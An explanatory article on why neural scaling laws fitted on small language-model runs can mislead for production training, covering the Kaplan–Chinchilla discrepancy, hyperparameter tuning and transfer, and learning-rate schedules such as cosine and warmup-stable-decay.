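# Why neural scaling laws fitted on small experiments can mislead when applied to how language models are actually trained

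## What a scaling law predicts and how a production run differs

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, measure their performance and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the performance of a larger model, often one that will cost hundreds or thousands of times more to train. Developers of large language models use such curves to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. However, the small models usually go through a simpler course of training than the large one will, and it is often unclear how well the curve still applies after that change.

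### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over text they kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The exponential of the loss is called the perplexity. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if the model always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct.

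Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N. The rule ignores the computation that grows with the length of text a model reads at once, and Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, that the rule may not hold for models with very long contexts.

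The standard form of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however good the training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. For their own data, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

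Because the exponents are so small, doubling N removes only about a fifth of the second term, and doubling D removes a little less than a fifth of the third. If one of these terms is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one barely lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a model capacity-limited when it is too small to represent what more data would add, and data-limited when it has more parameters than its data can train. It also treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, which seems right for the constants too. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about one half, but the measured ones are well below that.

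### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer often knows C in advance, from the number of chips available and the time for which they are free. Since 6ND must equal C, a model twice as large can see only half as much text. Replacing D by C/(6N) in the loss formula leaves a function of N alone, and its minimum lies where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, making the model slightly larger lowers the loss by as much as training it on correspondingly fewer tokens raises it. The optimal parameter count N grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), and the optimal number of tokens D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are close, both exponents are near one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's earlier law had put most of any new compute into larger models. In the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, the optimal ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

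With a budget of 10^21 FLOP and D = 20N, the budget equals 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is about 2.9 billion parameters and D is about 58 billion tokens. The formula then gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.247 + 0.398 = 2.335. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models at this budget, one with 2.80 billion parameters and one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's law recommended, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

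The same constants show that the predicted loss changes little near the minimum. Doubling the model to 5.8 billion parameters at the same budget raises the predicted loss to 2.369, while halving it to 1.4 billion lowers the loss slightly, to 2.331. The formula's own minimum is near 1.8 billion parameters and 50 tokens per parameter. This ratio differs from the figure of 20 because that figure comes from two other methods that the same team applied to its runs. The methods disagree considerably about the best size, but the formula predicts a difference in loss of less than 0.01 between their answers.

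### Why laboratories depend on small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI and discloses nearly everything about how it was trained. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The run cost about $2.75 million, which is modest by the standards of the largest laboratories. The team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. To choose the data mixture, it trained many proxy models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, one such proxy takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, while pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 10^24, some two million times as much.

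Developers ask different things of these small runs, and the accuracy they need differs accordingly.

The most literal use of a scaling law is to predict a loss, and under favourable conditions this works very well. Marin, an open language-model project, registered a forecast in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, based on runs with 300 times less compute. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, also predicted losses from runs with 300 times less compute. In both cases the large run used the same recipe as the small ones.

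Choosing an allocation tolerates more error. Loss changes little near the optimum, and the irreducible loss E drops out of the solution, so a developer with the wrong value for E could still split the budget correctly if the other constants were right. The exponents matter most, and the effect of an error in them grows with the distance of the extrapolation. For the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, the methods of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a best size of anywhere from 40 to 70 billion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried, so an estimate uncertain by almost a factor of two was good enough to improve greatly on existing practice.

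A low average prediction error is weak evidence that a method can rank two options correctly, such as two datasets or two optimizers. Ranking requires only the sign of the difference between them, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, but when the options are close, even a tiny error that affects one more than the other can reverse the order. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests a neural network that extrapolates benchmark results from partial training runs. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 2.04%, but it put competing model configurations in the right order only 75.6% of the time.

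### The stages of a production run

The loss formula describes a single stretch of training on one kind of data, whereas a production run has several stages that differ in their data and partly in their objectives.

Pretraining is the longest stage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, the first 15 trillion chosen mainly for diversity and the last 5 trillion mainly for quality. The developers also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over those last 5 trillion tokens. Because the data and the learning rate changed together, the loss curve alone doesn't show how much each change affected the loss.

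Many developers treat the late phase of training on better data as a separate stage, called mid-training or annealing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its usual length at 100 to 500 billion tokens, with more weight on mathematics, science and code, and describes its purpose as preparing the model for reinforcement learning. In some recent runs, this stage is much longer. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 10 trillion tokens of general text, then 1 trillion from the same corpus after much stricter filtering, then another 0.9 trillion to extend the length of text it can handle. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.2 trillion tokens of mid-training for a model of about 8 billion parameters.

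Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model still predicts the next token, but on chosen examples of good responses, often with long worked reasoning. This stage can also be large. ZAYA1-8B was trained on 660 billion tokens in SFT. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three successive RL stages, the first on tasks with checkable answers, the next on software engineering and the last on human preferences. The Olmo 3 team added a step between SFT and RL in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days, partly because the team repeated stages with different learning rates. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training, and of RL in particular,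 is less developed, so they had to find good settings by experiment.

Most published scaling studies train much smaller models than production runs do. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Production runs also use far more text per parameter. The most extreme case here is *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which trained a mixture-of-experts model on 25 trillion tokens. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any given token.

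| | Typical published study | Production run |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | A few settings tuned at one scale or taken from earlier work; Gadre and colleagues tuned at 20 tokens per parameter and reused the settings elsewhere | Settings carried over from smaller or earlier models; *Nemotron 3 Ultra* took most of its settings from a smaller sibling |
| Learning-rate schedule | One smooth decay, matched to the length of each run in Hoffmann and colleagues | Constant for 80% of training, then a decay, in *Nemotron 3 Nano*; a decay stretched or cut short in Ettinger and colleagues |
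| Tokens per parameter | About 20 | About 170 for the 32-billion Olmo 3 and 850 for the 7-billion one; about 8,300 per active parameter for Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Data mixture | Fixed for the whole run | Changes during the run; web text fell from 49% to 38% of tokens in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Repetition | Less than one pass over the data | Up to about 4 to 7 passes over scarce sources in Ettinger and colleagues |
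| Measure of success | Loss on held-out text | Benchmarks in mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning, and use in practice |
| Post-training | None | SFT, often preference tuning, and RL |

The left-hand column is a simplification. Gadre and colleagues themselves trained some models on up to 640 tokens per parameter and predicted benchmark averages as well as loss. But studies that depart from the standard setting in one row mostly keep to it in the others.

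### Three kinds of failure

When a forecast from small runs misleads, the fault can lie in three quite different places, and they call for different remedies.

The first is a poor fit, meaning that the formula fails to describe even runs of the kind that produced it. There may be too few runs, they may span too narrow a range, or the true relation may have another shape. Li and colleagues found that most papers that reported their number of data points fitted each law to fewer than 50. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the lines gave different model sizes at large budgets, so the real curve bends where their formula is straight. Researchers can often detect a poor fit easily by leaving the largest of the small runs out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts them.

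Leaving out the largest small run as a check does not help when a law is correct but the production run falls outside the conditions it covers. In the loss formula, D counts every token the model is trained on, including repeats. The Olmo 3 team had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and drew 152 billion from them, so the model was trained on each page about four and a half times on average. The formula treats all 152 billion tokens as new. Hoffmann and colleagues stated that their results seemed independent of the dataset as long as training did not exceed one pass over it. The check would not reveal the problem, because the largest small run also used only new text. Researchers have to reproduce the production condition, in this case repetition, in at least some of the small runs.

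Finally, a forecast can be accurate but predict a quantity other than the one that matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites an experiment in which the same RL recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training, not to size or architecture. A developer with a perfect forecast of pretraining loss for both families would probably still not have predicted this difference.

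The same difficulty arises much earlier, in the choice of data. Very small models score no better than chance on many tests of mathematics and code, so Ettinger and colleagues could not use those scores to compare data mixtures. Instead, they measured how much probability each small proxy model assigned to the text of the correct answer. This measure is informative even for small models, and the team first checked it on 25 small models from an earlier project. The mixture chosen for the full run therefore depended on how well 30-million-parameter models predicted this measure, and how well the measure tracked the scores the team wanted from a model a thousand times larger.

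## Tuning the small runs

The best-known scaling-law error concerned how to split compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.5, with their three methods giving 0.46 to 0.50 for model size. Given a thousand times more compute, a developer following the 2020 law would build a model 155 times larger and train it on 6.5 times more tokens, while one following the 2022 law would increase both about 32 times.

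*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. The ratio was also 1.7 for Jurassic-1, 1.2 for LaMDA, 1.1 for Gopher and only 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model of GPT-3's size is the best use of a compute budget only if the budget allows training on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but was smaller and trained on more tokens. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

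Kaplan's power law fitted its own data very well, so the fit did not reveal the flaws in its small runs. If a flaw in the training recipe raises the loss by the same proportion at every model size, the curve shifts but its slope stays the same. Several choices in the 2020 study instead raised the loss most for the smallest models, which changes the slope.

### From one exponent to the other

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had distorted Kaplan's scaling law. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all models and read off losses partway through, while the learning rate was still high. A shorter run with its own complete schedule would have reached a lower loss at the same point, so this made training on little data look worse than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still similarly attributes the first law to the early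 part of unfinished runs.

Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the first law, then correcting one thing at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs. For each compute budget, they drew an IsoFLOP curve and found the model size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to those sizes.

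| Training setup | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | The same, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb | Best size extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 | about 3 trillion |
| Output layer included in compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
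| Learning-rate decay added to the previous row | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
| Shorter warmup, settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out this layer and the embedding layer, which converts incoming tokens into lists of numbers, when they counted parameters and compute, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. Leaving out the output layer understates the compute of a large model by about 10% and that of a very small one by about 90%.

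Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team fixed it at 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models should have finished training before then, but they needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. This inflated the best number of tokens at small compute budgets. At larger budgets that number hardly had to grow, so nearly all additional compute appeared to belong in a larger model. When Porian and colleagues set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters, the exponent fell by another 0.1.

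The last correction concerned the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. At Kaplan's setting of about 524,000 tokens, a small model trained for its best length gets only a few hundred updates. Porian's team searched for better batch sizes and learning rates on models of 5 to 108 million parameters. They also had to adjust β2, which controls how long past gradients influence the optimizer, because the usual value of 0.95 worked badly with small batches. After this tuning, the exponent was 0.497, and extrapolating the law gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

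The final row uses a constant learning rate, so the second law does not depend on decay. Adding decay to otherwise untuned runs moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, probably because Kaplan's schedule stretched over 131 billion tokens, while the best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion. The learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5% in all of them, so they all lacked decay to nearly the same degree. With a constant rate, Porian's team could measure several budgets partway through a single run, and they still got an exponent of 0.5. Reading losses from unfinished runs therefore cannot be the main cause of Kaplan's result.

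The tilt is visible in the losses. The shorter warmup and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but barely changed it at the largest.

The close match with Chinchilla warrants some caution, because the extrapolation covers a factor of about 23,000 in compute and the team tuned only at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's law favours. They argue that tuning at this ratio is unlikely to have produced the result, because the original settings had already favoured small models trained on more tokens. The tuned settings also gave an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, where the team had done no tuning.

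### The share due to counting parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation, mostly with algebra. The number of embedding parameters is proportional to a model's width. If depth grows in step with width, the number of all other parameters is proportional to the cube of the width. Total size is therefore

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

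where N leaves out the embeddings and ω is about 47,500 for the models in Hoffmann's study. At 10 million non-embedding parameters, the embeddings make up half the model. At a billion they add less than 5%.

Pearce and Song put this expression into Hoffmann's loss formula and calculated the best model size for each budget if a researcher counted only N. On a logarithmic plot, the result is a curve rather than the straight line of a power law, and it is steepest around the sizes where the two parts of the model are similar in size. They then simulated training curves over the range Kaplan's team had studied, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and fitted a straight line. Its slope was 0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.78 with a later re-estimate, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

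They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule mattered less. The exponent was 0.46 with one decaying run per size and 0.49 with six runs of different lengths, the method used in Hoffmann's study. Using one untuned learning rate for all sizes gave 0.58. These models are tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time, but the comparison between the two counts is unusually clean because the training is identical.

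The two accounts appear to disagree about how much the counting matters. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to it, but correcting the count lowered Porian and colleagues' exponent only from 0.84 to 0.71. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 already included a mathematical correction for the unsuitable batch size. When Porian's team started from their tuned runs and restored only the old count and the old warmup, they got 0.717. How much of the gap each flaw accounts for depends on the order in which the flaws are corrected, and the published experiments don't establish a single way to divide it.

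### How much tuning small models need

Both studies found that using the same settings for every model size distorts the fitted law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much searching for good settings it takes to avoid this distortion. The survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer had reported that laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie's team suspected that most researchers had not tuned such models enough.

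The team fitted the standard loss formula to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions along the way, and kept the 268-million-parameter size for the final test. At each size they randomly sampled seven hyperparameters from wide ranges. These included the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and length of warmup. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. Each run went to 32 tokens per parameter at a constant learning rate. From eight points in each run, they branched off short runs in which the rate decayed, so each configuration gave results for eight amounts of data.

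To see the effect of a smaller search, they refitted the law to subsets of these runs. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. A researcher who tries a handful of learning rates at each size, as is common, could easily conclude that small models don't follow a scaling law at all.

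Small models need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. Lourie and colleagues counted the random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. (Bits per character is the loss converted to base 2 and divided by the number of characters, which allows comparisons between tokenizers.) The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one such configuration about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. Even this target is loose. If a token averages four to five characters, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of about 0.3 in the loss per token, ten times the increase from doubling the model size at a fixed budget in the example from Hoffmann's formula above.

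The exact shares depend on how widely the team searched, since narrower ranges would have excluded more of the bad settings. The trend is better supported because it also appeared in a second set of runs, which used random architectures and about 128 configurations at every size. The larger searches at small sizes therefore did not create it.

Lourie's team also estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings affect the loss near its minimum. This number, γ, fell as the models grew, eventually to one. After M random tries, the expected gap to the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). Halving that gap takes four times as many tries when γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many when γ is 1. Why γ falls is unclear. The team tried several models of how the best settings change with size and found none that worked consistently.

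Small models need the most tuning, and tuning them takes the least compute. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. The team estimates that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU. Porian and colleagues used about 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP on tuning and 1.5 × 10^20 on each scaling experiment with a constant learning rate, but judged afterwards that tuning only models of 57 million parameters or fewer would have given similar settings with 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

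### Does the parameter count matter?

Lourie and colleagues also compared six ways of counting parameters, with and without the embedding, the output layer and the cost of attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another). All six gave a reasonable scaling law, and they concluded that the counting method makes little difference. This seems to contradict the earlier explanations, in which the counting method was a leading cause of the error.

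The smallest of their models has two layers, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of about 50,500 tokens. Its output layer contains 3.2 million parameters, some 93% of the model's total by the Lourie team's count. Kaplan's definition leaves that layer out and gives the model only about 98,000 parameters. The largest model has 201 million parameters by Kaplan's definition and 270 million by the team's. The same models therefore span a factor of about 2,000 in Kaplan's count and 78 in the team's.

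A fitted law can compensate for much of this error because its constants are free to adjust. A distorted measure of size may do almost as well as a correct one at predicting the loss of a larger model in the same family, and Lourie's team judged the counts by this standard. The earlier dispute was about allocation, which requires converting model size into compute and then trading size against data. If the count understates the smallest model's compute by a factor of 35, the allocation will be wrong however well the curve predicts loss. The findings are compatible, and anyone who uses a law to choose a model size still has to count the output layer.

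Learning-rate decay hardly affected the best allocation of compute between model size and training data in Porian's experiments, but in Lourie's it cut the squared error of the predicted loss on the largest models by 98%. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and token budget halved the error.

### A test on an old question

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, a design choice that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. A transformer has many sublayers, each of which adds its output to its input. Normalization keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through these sublayers. The original 2017 design normalizes after the addition (post-norm), while most later models normalize the input to each sublayer (pre-norm). Pre-norm is easier to train, especially in deep models.

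The team fitted laws for both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. They tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size. Post-norm needed more, so they tried 511 at 4 million and 512 at 34 million, but still 128 at 134 million. Even so, good settings for post-norm were harder to find, and they became only slightly more common as the models grew. At 134 million parameters, pre-norm followed its fitted law closely and post-norm followed its own less closely. Pre-norm scaled better within the sizes tested.

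Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, E. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own E, but not if they shared one. Both versions predicted the held-back size about equally well, so the data did not show which assumption was right. One reason to prefer a shared E is that both designs were trained on the same text, and E is supposed to depend only on the text. But this reason comes from the meaning of the formula, and it also assumes that either design could get arbitrarily close to that limit.

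Lourie's team chose pre-norm because it performed better where they had data and was easier to tune throughout. They accept that this is a judgement, and they warn against picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss, because their estimates of E varied widely when they fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The case is encouraging, since a modest experiment reached a conclusion that the field had reached slowly. But the team knew the accepted answer and the deciding step left room for judgement, so a blind trial on an unsettled question would be a stronger test.

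The method has two other limits when applied to production models. The final test was at 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit and about 64 times its compute, but most real forecasts extrapolate much further. The method also applies only when the training data stays the same. In these experiments, models with equal loss had similar benchmark scores, whatever their size or design. Lourie and colleagues expect that relation to break when the data changes, so they don't recommend the method for choosing data.

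### Carrying settings to larger models

Nobody can try 256 configurations of a production model, so developers have to infer its settings from smaller ones. One approach is to define the hyperparameters so that their best values don't change with model size. The best-known version is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues proposed. With the usual optimizers, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. In a layer twice as wide, each neuron adds up twice as many of these movements, so its output can change about twice as much, and a learning rate that suited the narrow model may be too high. Under μP, developers adjust each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to width, so that updates have a similar effect in wide and narrow models.

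*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yang's team used settings from a model of about 40 million parameters to train one of 6.7 billion, with about 7% additional compute. However, the method requires changes to the model's code and does not cover how the best learning rate depends on the amount of data.

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and fit a scaling law to the best settings themselves. Porian and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls roughly as N^(−0.36) and the best batch size grows as N^0.70. They fitted these laws on models of up to 108 million parameters and checked them on one of 901 million. A more detailed attempt is Step Law, which Houyi Li and colleagues based on about 3,700 runs with models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters:

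best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the formulas give a peak learning rate of about 0.001 and a batch size of about 440,000 tokens. Within the range of the original runs, these predictions led to a loss within 0.094% of the best found by exhaustive search.

Romanyukov and colleagues tested the law on much smaller models. Their main analysis used 815 runs of models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. Step Law's learning rate was too high in every case, by a median factor of about four. The overestimate shrank as the models grew, from a factor of about 5 at the smallest size to 3.3 at the largest. Power laws still described the best settings well, and the best batch size still depended on the amount of data and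 not on model size, but the constants were different. The refitted laws were 0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238 for the learning rate and 0.00036 × D^0.931 for the batch size.

Model size may not be the only cause. The team's runs also differed from Step Law's in their text, warmup length and vocabulary, which had 2,048 tokens rather than about 50,000. The team ran each configuration with only one random seed. They had two diagnostic cases between 2 and 59 million parameters, both at 5 million, so the law is still largely untested in that range, where many proxy models lie.

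A forecast depends more on how the formulas extrapolate to larger models. For the same model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the refitted formulas give a learning rate of 0.00075 and a batch of 1.4 million tokens. The learning rate is close to Step Law's, which is surprising for a 500-fold extrapolation in model size, but the batch is three times as large as Step Law's. Porian's formula, also fitted at 20 tokens per parameter, gives a learning rate of about 0.002. The three carefully fitted laws differ by a factor of about three on the learning rate of a fairly small model. Differences in weight decay and other settings may explain part of this, so a developer should borrow such a law only together with its training recipe.

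These disagreements matter less if a model tolerates a wide range of settings. Lourie and colleagues think larger models do, and that this is why many methods of transfer work reasonably well. Their measurements support this up to 268 million parameters but don't extend to the size of production models. In the first round of Romanyukov's experiments, however, Step Law's settings gave small models a median loss 3.6% above the best available, compared with less than 0.1% in the range used to fit the formula. If a developer used the formula at every size, it would inflate the smallest models' losses the most, so the fitted curve would fall too steeply and the forecast for the target run would probably be too optimistic.

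## Matching the learning-rate schedule

A developer moving from small runs to a large one has to carry over the learning-rate schedule as well as a good peak rate. The rate changes during training, and the loss at any point depends on how far the rate has already fallen. Two runs with the same model, data and peak rate can therefore have clearly different losses after the same number of tokens. A scaling law that contains only parameter count N and token count D cannot capture this difference, so it holds only for runs whose schedules resemble those of the runs used to fit it.

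### The common schedules

Most schedules start with a warmup and differ in how the rate comes down afterwards. In a cosine schedule it starts to fall at once, slowly at first, and usually ends at 10% of its peak:

learning rate at step t = peak × (0.55 + 0.45 × cos(πt/T))

T is the planned number of steps after warmup. The learning rate is at 87% of its peak a quarter of the way through the run, 55% at the halfway point, and 23% after three quarters. Because T appears in the formula, the developer has to choose the length of the run before it starts.

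A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, called the cooldown or annealing. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) compared WSD with a cosine schedule on a 210-million-parameter model. With a decay over the last 20% of steps, WSD reached almost the same final loss as cosine at several training lengths, though its best peak rate was about half as high. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.26 with cosine and 46.20 with WSD using a linear decay.

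The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the same result for cosine, linear and WSD schedules. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found a larger difference. In models trained on 80 tokens per parameter, a linear decay from the peak to zero ended about 0.84% better than the best WSD run.

### Why the loss drops when the rate does

At each step the optimizer uses one batch to estimate which way to move the weights. Part of that estimate points towards lower loss on all text, and part is noise from the batch. A high learning rate moves the model quickly in the useful direction, but the noise keeps pushing it away from the lowest loss nearby. When the rate falls, the noise moves the model less and it settles. A WSD run therefore shows a long, slow decline in loss and then a steep drop, while a cosine run spreads the same drop over most of its length.

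Hägele's team measured the loss at points on a straight line between a model's weights before and after the cooldown. The loss fell smoothly along the line, so the decay seems to move the model into a nearby region of lower loss. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the shape of both loss curves, including the steep drop, from a mathematical bound for convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. For a constant learning rate, the bound contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the cooldown removes that term. A language model's loss is not convex, and the bound applies to a simpler optimizer than the one generally used, so the agreement is surprising and does not yet fully explain the curves.

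### Reading a run before it has finished

Suppose a team trains a model on 100 billion tokens with a cosine schedule and uses the loss at the halfway point to estimate the loss of a 50-billion-token run. At that point the learning rate is still 55% of its peak, so noise is still adding to the loss. A run planned for 50 billion tokens would have lowered its rate to 10% of the peak by then and would have a lower loss after the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed this, and it was later confirmed by Hägele's team, who found that the best model at every training length they checked came from the cosine schedule that ended at that length.

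Because the error disappears towards the end of the run, the loss curve looks too steep. With Hoffmann's constants, going from 50 to 100 billion tokens lowers the data term of the loss from 0.415 to 0.342. If the loss at the halfway checkpoint is 0.05 too high, the second half of training appears to lower the loss by 0.123 instead of 0.073, and the team would credit the additional data with an improvement that came from the falling learning rate. A fit to these two points, with the other terms known, gives a data exponent β of 0.44 instead of 0.28. At a trillion tokens, this fit predicts a loss almost 0.06 too low.

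The slope stays nearly right if all the checkpoints come from early in a very long schedule, as Kaplan's did, because their losses are too high by similar amounts.

Continuing a finished cosine run does not help either. Its final learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising the rate again makes the loss jump and recover only slowly.

### Many finished runs from one

With cosine schedules, a team that wants losses at four training lengths has to train each model four times from the beginning. The team can instead train each model once at a constant learning rate, save checkpoints along the way, and start a short decay from each checkpoint to get a finished run at each length.

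Separate runs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter process 70 tokens per parameter in total. A single run to 25, plus a branch for each shorter length that decays the learning rate over the last 10% of that length, processes 25 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 29.5. Assuming these lengths, Hägele and colleagues estimate that with branching, the models in Hoffmann's study would have taken 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5.59 × 10^23. In their own tests on models of 33 to 360 million parameters, the branches matched separately trained cosine runs almost exactly. Lourie's team used the same kind of branches in the tuning experiments above.

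The drawback is that all branches share one peak learning rate. In the theory of Schaipp and colleagues, the best peak rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the training length, so a run four times as long needs half the rate. A rate tuned for the shortest branch would be too high for the longest, and the fitted law would underestimate the benefit of more data. Schaipp's team lowered the rate according to the theory when they extended training runs for models with 124 and 210 million parameters, and the models improved noticeably.

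Some researchers skip even the decay branches and compare options at a constant learning rate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tested this approach on warmup lengths, using a 100-million-parameter model and a single random seed. The ranking mostly stayed the same after decay, but at high peak rates decay sometimes favoured a longer warmup. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) compares ways of combining images and text in one model. Adding decay to a law fitted at a constant rate did not change the paper's conclusion but reduced the difference between early and late fusion. A constant-rate comparison may therefore rank the options correctly but exaggerate the benefit of the better one.

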